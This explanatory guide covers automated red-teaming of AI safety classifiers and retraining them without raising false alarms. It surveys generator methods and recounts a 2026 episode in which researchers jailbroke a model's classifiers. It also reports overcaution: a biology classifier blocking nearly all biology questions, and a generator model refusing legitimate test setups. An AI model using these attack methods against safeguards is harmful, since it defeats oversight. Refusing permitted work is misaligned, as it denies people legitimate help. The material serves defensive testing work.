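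Clustering groups the embeddings and counts the groups. The copied sentences don't inflate this count, because they form two clusters however often the generator repeats them. But the count depends on how finely the method divides the texts, and nonsense can form its own cluster. A larger batch also tends to fill more clusters, so the tester should compare batches of equal size. It helps to fix the clusters on a reference collection before the test starts and to count only those that contain a confirmed miss.

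| Measure | What counts as new | How the score can rise without a new weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled categories | A harm dimension absent from earlier examples | Judge errors; splitting categories |
| Embedding distance | A text far from earlier ones | Changes of subject, style or language |
| Clusters | A group with no earlier examples | Finer clusters; larger batches; nonsense |

The problem is more serious when a generator optimizes for one of these measures, because it will search for whatever raises the score. An operator can guard against this by using one measure to guide the generator and another to evaluate it. Categories and clusters make a reasonable pair, since changing only the subject doesn't create a new category and splitting a category doesn't create a new cluster.

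All three measures describe the text, but the operator wants to know about the classifier. A more direct test is to retrain a copy of the classifier on the earlier misses and see whether it still misses the new text. If it catches the text, the text was probably another example of a known weakness, however unusual it looked. If it doesn't, the earlier examples didn't cover the problem. This test takes too much computation to run on every candidate, and the result can vary between training runs. But an operator who already retrains regularly can run it on each batch of confirmed misses with little extra computation.

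## Choose a method for generating examples

In most generators, a program writes a candidate, the system under test responds, a judge scores the result, and the program uses the score to decide what to write next. The methods differ mainly in how they use the score, which determines how much access, starting material and computing power they need.

Nearly all the published results come from attacks on language models, which count as successful if the model gives a harmful answer. The prompt itself may be harmless, in which case an input classifier would be right to pass it. So the search methods can be used on safety classifiers, but their published success rates don't apply there. Lal's test of Discover-Adapt and Redwood's injury project are among the few experiments that targeted a classifier.

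### Asking a model for test cases

The simplest method is to prompt a language model to write test questions, without giving it examples or further training. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to test a chatbot built on the same model. They gave Gopher the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million different questions. A smaller model trained to spot offensive language flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%). Writing a prompt for a new kind of test typically took the team a few minutes.

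They then tried to learn from those failures. Putting five earlier questions in the prompt, favoring ones that had drawn offensive answers, raised the rate of such answers without much loss of variety. Training the generator on the successful questions raised the rate about as much but made the questions less varied. The team also used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward, in this case based on how offensive the answer was. Over 40% of the resulting questions drew offensive answers, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked.

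A safety classifier would be right to allow the invisibility question. At most 19% of the questions generated by reinforcement learning were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of a set written by paid human testers. The human-written questions would therefore have been a better starting point for testing an input classifier, although the chatbot's offensive answers would make good tests for an output classifier.

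The chatbot dates from 2022, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current models. Plain prompting is still a sensible first step because it quickly shows roughly which kinds of harm get through.

### Why rewarding success alone causes mode collapse

Suppose a generator can write several kinds of example. It writes kind i with probability qᵢ, and a text of that kind succeeds with probability sᵢ. If the reward counts only success, its average value is

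R = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ.

The generator's average reward is a weighted average of the success rates of the kinds of example it writes, so it is highest when the generator writes only the most successful kind. If three kinds work 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, an even mix gives an average reward of 0.5, and writing only the first kind gives 0.6. Writing only the first kind would still be best if the second worked 59.9% of the time.

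A novelty term makes repetition costly. One simple version subtracts the chance that two texts picked at random are of the same kind, multiplied by a weight λ:

R = Σ qᵢsᵢ − λ Σ qᵢ².

At the new optimum, writing slightly more of any kind still in use must bring the same gain, m:

sᵢ − 2λqᵢ = m, so qᵢ = (sᵢ − m)/(2λ).

The more successful kinds still get larger shares, but the best one no longer makes up the whole mix unless λ is very small. The table shows the optimal mix, in rounded shares, for these three kinds and a fourth that never succeeds.

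| λ | Kind A (works 60%) | Kind B (50%) | Kind C (40%) | Kind D (0%) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 52% |
| 2 | 31% | 28% | 26% | 16% | 43% |

At λ = 0.5, the generator's success rate is 8 points lower, but it exposes three weaknesses instead of one. At λ = 2, about a sixth of its output is text that never works, produced only because it is different.

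Multiplying success by novelty avoids this waste, since a failed text then earns nothing however unusual it is. A reward for testing a classifier also needs a factor for harm:

reward = harmful under the policy × passed by the classifier × different from earlier finds.

Without the first factor, the generator could earn the reward by writing harmless text, which the classifier passes correctly.

### Training with a reward for difference

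*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) used a multiplied reward. The generator was about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now well out of date.

A language model first turned 5,000 requests from a public dataset into goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target's answer met it. The generator then made several attempts at each goal, and could see its earlier attempts. Its reward multiplied four scores:

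- whether the attack succeeded
- how closely the first attempt followed an example written for that goal
- how much each later attempt differed from the most similar earlier one
- whether the prompt was short enough, because the generator had learned to look more varied by adding arbitrary text

The difference score was

1 − highest similarity to any earlier attempt.

In one version, the team removed the part of each embedding that represented the goal, so only changes in style or tactic counted as different. This makes it harder to raise the score by changing the goal.

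The table gives results on unseen goals, averaged over three training runs for the trained versions. Variety is based on cosine similarity, and a higher figure means more varied attacks.

| Generator | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| With generated goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 |
| With a difference reward as well | 86% | 0.15 |
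| With a difference reward for style only | 79% | 0.14 |

Rewarding success alone produced almost no variety, as the formula predicts. Adding generated goals and examples raised the variety score from 0.02 to 0.11, and rewarding difference added only another 0.03 or 0.04. All the trained versions were still less varied than the untrained one.

But these success rates count any answer that OpenAI's Moderation API, itself a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe. When the team checked whether the answers met the assigned goals, the rate was 15% without the difference reward and 3% with it. The generator had largely ignored the goals and learned to make the target produce whatever the API would flag. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that a generator has tested every policy clause an operator gave it.

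Training results also varied a lot between runs. The team tested an earlier method that penalises similarity to previous batches, and its success rate averaged 69% with a spread of 42 points. Its attacks scored as somewhat varied but looked fairly uniform to human readers. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards based on past attacks encourage diversity at first but work less well as optimisation continues.

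### Keeping an archive of varied examples

An archive gives each kind of example its own slot, so a very successful kind can't simply push out the others. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, set up a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each of the 100 cells. Their program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
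2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the destination's category and style.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the answer with the one that the destination's current prompt produced.
5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

Rewriting works well because a prompt that succeeds in one category may need only small changes to succeed in another. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch did worse.

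After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts succeeded against two small Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now dated. Without the similarity check in step 3, success rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The program was reusing its most effective prompts in several cells, so the full grid held fewer than 100 different attacks.

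The method needs only query access. The program wrote its own starting prompts, although the team supplied handwritten examples for each attack style. The method's main weakness is that someone has to choose the categories in advance. The grid also limits how many prompts the method can return, and Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) is a later version of this kind of search.

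When the target is a classifier, its score can replace the comparison in step 4, provided a separate judge has confirmed that both texts are harmful. If the classifier returns only a verdict, most candidates will tie, and the program will have little to guide it until it finds the first harmful text the classifier misses.

A program can also require variety instead of rewarding it. Wei and colleagues required their prompts to reach a minimum level of diversity and to cover most of six threat categories. Dropping the diversity requirement halved the number of new attack patterns from 12 to six. Dropping the coverage requirement only reduced total findings from 47 to 44, but those 44 came from just two categories. Doubling the limit from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 added two findings. These are small counts from one language model, and the tables are hard to reconcile, because adding a component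 lowers detection accuracy to 76% in one table and removing the same component lowers it to 76% in another.

### Recombining known material

A generator can also start from a large collection of known attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Choosing one request and two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations, far too many to try.

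The team, at the bank Capital One, trained a small neural network to choose among them. In each trial, it estimates how likely each of 500 random combinations is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random score for each from the resulting range and picks the highest. Unfamiliar combinations have wide ranges, so they sometimes score highest and get tested. A language model turns the chosen combination into a prompt. The network represents texts by their meaning, so one success also raises its estimates for similar requests. It can't reuse a combination that has already succeeded.

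One setting controls how much the network explores. The table shows 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, an open language model from 2024.

| Selection | Successful attacks | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| Network, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Network, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

With less exploration, the network had five times as many successes as random selection but only 22% more distinct requests. A tester who wants to know which harms get through would do better with more exploration, despite the much lower success rate. One who wants many different tactics for the same harms might choose less exploration.

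The training partly transferred to a different target. A network trained on Mistral-7B and used unchanged on Llama-3-70B, with less exploration, succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 9% for random selection and 45% for a network trained on Llama-3-70B itself. A team that can make only a few queries to its own classifier might therefore train on an open classifier first, but Zymet and colleagues tested transfer only between language models.

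Recombination depends on its source material. It can search known attacks thoroughly, but a new harm category may have no collection to search.

### Training one generator for many goals

Padmakumar and colleagues tried to avoid that dependence by training a generator that takes a description of any goal. The generator was expensive to train, and its gains on unfamiliar goals were modest.

A larger model wrote specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise the request, which were combined into 36,220 training prompts. One pass through them took about 15 hours on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors. The best version needed three passes, or about 720 processor-hours. The generator wrote five attacks for each prompt, so each pass sent about 181,000 attacks to the target. That many queries is practical for a team running its own copy of the target but probably not for an outsider paying for each one.

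Adding a reward for variety had mixed results. In one configuration, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on unfamiliar goals and slightly less often on familiar ones. With the settings that had worked best before, the same reward made training collapse, and almost no attacks succeeded. The team couldn't explain the collapse. It also ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

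### Agents that run a whole campaign

An agent is a language model that can plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one built by the security firm Dreadnode. The operator states an objective in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 scoring methods, then runs the tests and reports the findings. It mainly saves the operator from setting up each test by hand.

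In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout, one operator turned 68 written goals into 674 attacks in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. About 85% of the attacks succeeded.

The trial used only three types of attack and five transformations. A full assessment takes days. The 674 attacks may have required many more than 674 queries, because some methods revise a prompt repeatedly. Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the success rate is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The toolkit includes attacks on conventional classifiers, but this trial tested a language model.

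Dreadnode hasn't formally compared the agent with human experts. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning and at new kinds of systems with little history of attacks. Experts using automated tools have also found universal jailbreaks in a system that participants in Anthropic's bounty had not broken.

### Access, cost and refusals

All six methods can work without access to the target's internals. The table compares their other requirements. For reinforcement learning, the figure of 25,000 assumes five attempts at each of Beutel's 5,000 goals.

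| Method | What the team needs besides query access | Published scale or cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted generation | A short prompt | 500,000 questions without training | Low success rate |
| Archive search | Categories and styles | 2,000 rounds for 100 prompts | Fixed categories |
| Reinforcement learning with a difference reward | A trainable generator and many goals | At least 25,000 attacks per pass | Unstable; may ignore goals |
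| Learned recombination | A large collection of known attacks | 10,000 trials; 70–120 GPU-hours | Limited to known material |
| General-purpose generator | A description of the goal, once trained | About 720 GPU-hours to train | Small gains on new goals |
| Campaign agent | A stated objective | 674 attacks in about three hours | Refusals; depends on known attacks |

Testing a classifier should usually take less computation than testing a large language model. In the recombination experiments, Llama-3-70B occupied four of the ten processors, while Mistral-7B occupied one of seven. Many safety classifiers are about as large as Mistral-7B or smaller, so a run against one would probably fall near the lower end of the 70-to-120-hour range. An input classifier also saves computation because it doesn't have to write an answer.

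The generator may refuse to write attacks, because it is usually a language model with its own safeguards. Dheekonda reported that the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests, including some on self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, because its underlying model treated the objective as harmful. For this reason, Dreadnode used a Kimi model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to write and judge the attacks.

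Beutel and colleagues started from a model without refusal training, but an ordinary safety-trained model can also work. Padmakumar and colleagues turned one, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, into an effective generator through further training.

The generator's refusals can distort a test report. If it refuses 90% of requests about self-harm and 10% of those about insults, the count of missed self-harm examples will be low even if the classifier misses both kinds equally often. The operator should record refusals for each category and compare categories by misses per valid example.

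### Why published success rates aren't comparable

The same method can have very different success rates depending on how many tries count as one. Zymet's network succeeded in 45% of single attempts against Llama-3-70B. In a second test, the generator had up to 150 tries at each request, and the team counted one success as enough. The rate was then 93%. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only 1.8% would be enough to reach that figure:

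1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.93.

The second test also used different requests and another judge, so the number of tries may not explain the whole difference.

Changing only the judge can matter even more. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours. One judge counted eight successes and another counted 66. In their cybersecurity tests, an automatic judge marked every prompt as successful against four models, while human experts put the success rate between 80% and 94%.

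Some rates also describe only the examples left after selection. The 92% for *Rainbow Teaming* is the share of successful prompts in the final archive, after 2,000 rounds of replacing weaker prompts. By contrast, Perez's 3.7% covers every question the untrained generator produced. The lower figure doesn't show that prompting is a worse method, since Perez's team could have discarded the failures and reported a rate near 100%.

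A comparison of two methods is fair only if both have the same target, judge and budget. They should be compared by the number of distinct misses that people have confirmed, because the operator runs the tests to find those misses.

### A worked choice

Suppose a company adds a category for fraudulent job offers to its policy. Its testers can send texts to the classifier and see the scores, but can't access its weights. They have 20,000 queries and 40 hours of people's time, enough for 1,200 texts at two minutes each. There are no labelled examples of the new category.

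Learned recombination is a poor fit because there is no collection to draw on. Reinforcement learning could use up all the queries before finishing its first pass, and another run might give a different result. A general-purpose generator would be worth trying if one were already available, but the likely gain doesn't justify training one for a single category. An agent could save setup time, but the team would still need to give it a reliable judge for job fraud.

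The best choice is probably plain prompting followed by an archive search:

1. People write 50 varied examples and a rubric based on the new policy.
2. A language model writes several thousand more. A model judge removes texts that look harmless before they use up queries, and the team sends 5,000 of the rest to the classifier.
3. People check up to 150 of the texts that the classifier passed. The confirmed misses become the first entries in the archive.
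4. The team sets up a grid of eight kinds of job fraud and five formats, such as an email or a public advertisement. It spends 12,000 queries on the 40 cells, an average of 300 each, and keeps the 15 lowest-scoring texts in every cell. People check all 600.
5. People label another 400 texts, including some that the judge rejected, to measure its errors.
6. The last 3,000 queries go to kinds of fraud that people notice while reading the results but that the original grid left out.

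Keeping 15 texts per cell also gives the team more material for retraining than a single winner would.

The team should compare the two searches before it uses the whole query budget. Suppose the first search finds 60 confirmed misses of six kinds in 5,000 queries, and the archive search finds 200 more in the next 5,000, all of the same six kinds. The archive search has then mostly produced variations, so the team should stop it and use the remaining queries to test new examples written by people.

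The choice would change with different resources. A company with thousands of labelled fraud reports could try recombination. A company that adds new categories every month and runs its own copy of the classifier could justify training a general-purpose generator, because it would use the generator in many tests.

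## Retrain the classifier without blocking more legitimate requests

Once people have confirmed a batch of misses, the simplest way to train the classifier on them is to add them to the training set as harmful examples. But this can cause more false alarms even if the classifier learns nothing about the new attacks.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 harmful texts and 90,000 harmless ones, and the team adds another 10,000 harmful texts that closely resemble the old ones. The odds that a training text is harmful have doubled, from 1:9 to 2:9. A classifier that fits this data well will double the odds it gives to every text:

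new score/(1 − new score) = 2 × old score/(1 − old score).

A harmless message that used to score 0.40 now scores 0.57, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 starts to block it. The classifier also misses fewer attacks. Lowering the old classifier's threshold to 0.33 would have had exactly the same effect, but the team might credit the new examples for the improvement.

To find out whether retraining helped, the team has to set the new classifier's threshold so that it flags the same share of legitimate text as the old one, and then compare how many attacks each misses. The new classifier will miss fewer only if it has learned to tell the new attacks from legitimate requests that look like them, so its training data needs examples of both.

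### Building training data from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn mostly from synthetic examples based on a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues built the training data in five steps:

1. They wrote the rules. In the chemical weapons constitution, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful, while explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
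2. A language model without refusal training wrote queries for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals, which would have carried the wrong label in a set of harmful answers.
3. Programs translated and paraphrased the examples or rewrote them with known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. This is called augmentation, and each new version keeps the original's label.
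4. A model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
5. The team added ordinary harmless queries and answers, which it collected from contractors rather than from users.

The team augmented both harmless and harmful examples for the prototype that bounty hunters attacked. If they had translated only the harmful examples into French, the classifier could have learned to associate French with harm.

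The harmless half of the constitution also helps limit refusals of legitimate requests, and Sharma and colleagues call it essential for this. After the bounty, they greatly expanded it, added more kinds of augmentation and reset the thresholds. On the same subject matter, the improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with the roughly 44% that the prototype had refused. Fewer of the bounty hunters' old attacks succeeded, but those attacks were aimed at the earlier version, so the gain in robustness is less certain than the fall in false alarms.

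The team also held the false-alarm rate fixed and varied the training. Larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, as did those trained on more data or with more kinds of augmentation. Better training can therefore reduce misses without the trade-off of moving a threshold.

To choose the final thresholds, the team tried many combinations for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single-message WildChat requests. Compared with the unguarded model, it could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of WildChat's longer conversations and at most 5 points more of OR-Bench, a public set of harmless requests that look harmful.

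When a tester finds a harm that the rules don't mention, the team needs to add a rule for it, or a new kind of augmentation if the finding is a new way of disguising a familiar harm. In either case, the team can generate thousands of examples without collecting them by hand. If the tester finds that the classifier has started flagging a legitimate activity, the team can add that activity to the harmless rules.

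### Multiplying a few observed attacks

Rewriting a constitution and rebuilding the data takes time, and an attack may already be in use. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a classifier can adapt after seeing only one or a few examples of each new attack. Their best method worked like this:

1. Give an observed attack to a language model, which summarises its strategy and writes attacks of the same kind for other harmful requests. The team made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
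2. Mix the results with an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat.
3. Fine-tune the input classifier on the mixture, in a single pass.
4. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses as many requests as it did before.

The benchmark used six published attack strategies against three language models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. Llama Guard 2 screened the inputs to all three. Each strategy had a form that the defender could observe and an unseen variant, such as one with a different encoding. The team ran the attacks on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests, one for training and two for testing, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising the requests. A model judge decided whether an attack had drawn a harmful answer.

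With one observed example of each strategy, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same form by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%. The variants therefore still had 6.4% of their original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that remained for attacks of the same form.

After training on 1,000 new variations per strategy, the attack success rate across both tests was about 1.3%. It was 12% when the team only repeated the observed attacks until the training set was equally large. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variations cut the rate by about 40%, although the improvement from model to model wasn't steady.

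The team also had a language model write text-matching patterns (regular expressions) that blocked the observed attacks. On familiar attacks, these patterns did nearly as well as fine-tuning, but they did much worse on the variants.

All five methods in the study increased refusals of harmless requests, and fine-tuning had the smallest effect. But the harmless requests for both training and testing came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned to recognize WildChat text. The dataset's creators had also filtered out inappropriate content, so it probably contains few of the borderline requests that a stricter classifier would flag first. Until operators measure the increase on their own traffic, they should expect it to be larger than in the study.

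Some of the generated attacks were also harmless. One was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked how to make a community emergency warning device. The training sets contained about 1,000 texts per strategy, the same as the number of attempts, so the team evidently kept these failures and labelled them as attacks. A classifier trained on them may block legitimate questions. Having a judge check the generated texts before training would identify many of these failures, which could then be removed or, in some cases, relabelled and kept as harmless counterparts.

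The variants were fairly similar to attacks the classifier had seen, so the 93.6% isn't an estimate of protection against an entirely new strategy. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to evade it. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, recommend using rapid response alongside their classifiers rather than instead of them.

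### False alarms as a budget

If a service handles 100 million requests a day, each 0.01 percentage point increase in the false alarm rate adds 10,000 false alarms a day. The operator can set a limit on the total rate it will accept, and each new fix uses up part of that limit.

The published rates for Constitutional Classifiers would give these totals:

| System | Share of traffic affected | Requests per day |
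|---|---|---|
| Improved method, same subject matter as the bounty prototype | 1.74% | 1,740,000 |
| Improved method, chemical weapons rules only | 0.38% | 380,000 |
| 2026 system with a probe | 0.05% | 50,000 |

The last two figures measure slightly different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when the team added classifiers to a model that already refused some requests. The 0.05% is the share of traffic the newer system flagged in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without blocking anything, and some of those flags may have been correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two figures directly, and the difference is large enough that the improvement is almost certainly real.

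The 0.38% comes from only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Treating these as a simple count gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.23% to 0.59%. At 100 million requests a day, that is 230,000 to 590,000 extra refusals.

Part of the improvement probably came from how the newer system reads an answer as the model writes it. If each token had an independent 0.001% chance of a false alarm, a 500-token answer would have a chance of

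1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

Scores for neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but a single odd score can still end a harmless answer. Cunningham's team trained its probe on the average score over a sliding window of tokens, so that a text counts as harmful only if the score stays high. The older output classifier had learned from a mixture of two scores:

training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far.

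The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, one high score anywhere in a harmless answer counted as an error, just as it would in use.

A budget also prevents false alarms from building up slowly. Suppose an operator starts with a false-positive rate of 0.05% and retrains every month, adding 0.002 percentage points each time. Each increase looks small, but after a year the rate is 0.074%, and the system wrongly flags 24,000 more requests a day than it did at the start. Each release should therefore meet a fixed ceiling, regardless of the previous release's rate.

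The ceiling needs to apply to particular groups of users too. An increase of 0.05 percentage points across 100 million requests is 50,000 more false alarms. If debugging questions make up 5% of traffic and account for all the new false alarms, their false alarm rate rises by a full percentage point. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

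### Claude Fable 5: launch, suspension and repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

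Anthropic had deliberately accepted many false alarms. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

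Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

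The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

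A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic said in its statement that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known vulnerabilities. It later tested at least eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration.

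Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, but the company was testing its own defence. Anthropic also concedes that the technique got past the classifier. The vulnerability work was inside the safety margin, so the classifier should have blocked it under the system's own settings, even if the answers gave an attacker little help.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

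On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented. Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

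The government disclosed less about what had changed. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In his letter, he said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cited Reuters. Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In July, the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the restrictions had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

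### Reducing the false alarms afterwards

Anthropic took longer to reduce the false alarms than to block the reported technique. At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes the fix. The team rewrote the constitution, which contains the written rules, to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, built new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system switched to the weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions.

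Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful biology and research that could be used for both good and harm, but it gives no miss rate for either version. Without those rates, an outsider can't tell how much of the 85% came from distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones more accurately and how much came from blocking less.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity classifier, partly because it had changed its policy to let users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The change turned previously correct flags on vulnerability searches into false alarms, so part of the improvement did not require a more accurate classifier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the benefit more cautiously, as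 roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

Most of the Amazon researchers' June findings involved discovering vulnerabilities, which the September policy seems to allow. A team that trained its classifier on those findings would need to relabel them, or the classifier would keep blocking work that the policy permits.

### What blocking 99% of one technique shows

The 99% figure is good evidence that the new classifier recognises the reported technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how varied they were. By the rule of three, about 300 independent attempts without a miss would be enough to support a 99% claim.

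Even against this technique, a 1% miss rate can let someone succeed if they keep trying. Anthropic's claim that the answers that get through are too vague to be useful therefore matters as much as the miss rate, and it needs its own test.

The 99% figure is much weaker evidence about other techniques. The team trained the classifier to block this technique, so testing it on the same technique resembles Peng's test on familiar attacks. In that benchmark, even close variants kept 16 times as much of their original success rate as the familiar attacks did. The ratio could be quite different for Fable 5, but there is no reason to expect the same 99% for a variant, let alone for an attack that works in another way.

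The block rate also has to be reported with a false-alarm rate. Anthropic said that routine coding was flagged more often, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more code of every kind.

A more informative test would pair each attack with a legitimate request that looks similar, much as Vidgen's annotators wrote minimal edits that flipped the label. Suppose a team tests 1,000 attacks and 1,000 matching debugging requests, and the classifier blocks 990 of the attacks. If it blocks only 20 of the debugging requests, it has learned to tell the two apart, but if it blocks 600, it has mostly learned to recognise their shared subject.

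### Checks before release

A retrained classifier should pass several tests before it replaces the current one. The limits below are examples, and each operator would set its own according to the harm.

| Check | What to test | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks | Attack families absent from training | No more misses than the current classifier |
| Old failures | Confirmed misses from earlier releases | At least 99% caught, including every severe one |
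| False alarms | A million recent conversations, plus samples from the most affected groups | 0.05% overall and 0.5% in any group |

The team has to hold out whole attack families, meaning sets of examples that work in the same way. If it splits a family at random, near-copies of the training examples end up in the test set. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attacks that used techniques and transformations absent from their training augmentation, including some designed to get past classifiers. They also removed prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer from an unguarded model, since blocking an attack that wouldn't have worked proves little.

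Thousands of attacks can come from only a few families. If a test has ten families, a change in how the classifier handles one can move the result by ten percentage points, so the team should report each family separately. Once the team trains the classifier on a held-out family, it needs to move that family to the list of old failures and hold out a new one.

Rerunning old failures shows whether training on new attacks has made the classifier worse at recognising earlier ones, which is more likely when the new examples greatly outnumber the old. If the old failures are also in the training set, the classifier may pass only because it has memorised them. The team can keep a few variations on every old failure out of training and test those as well. It should also check the labels whenever the policy changes.

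The simplest way to check for a rise in false alarms is to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations. People then need to read only the conversations on which the classifiers disagree. With two separate samples, detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.06% would take about 860,000 conversations for each classifier, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the change and the usual 5% significance level. A large operator can run the classifiers on that many conversations, but people can't read them all.

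Suppose, out of a million conversations, the new classifier flags 180 that the old one passed and passes 80 that the old one flagged. At two minutes each, one person can read all 260 in about nine hours. That person might find that 150 of the new flags are false alarms, or that most mark real harm the old classifier missed.

These checks can change which classifier a team releases. In this invented example, the team has two candidates for fixing a newly reported technique:

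| | Current classifier | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported technique blocked | 40% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Held-out families caught | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Old failures caught | 99.5% | 96% | 99.4% |
| False alarms | 0.045% | 0.090% | 0.048% |

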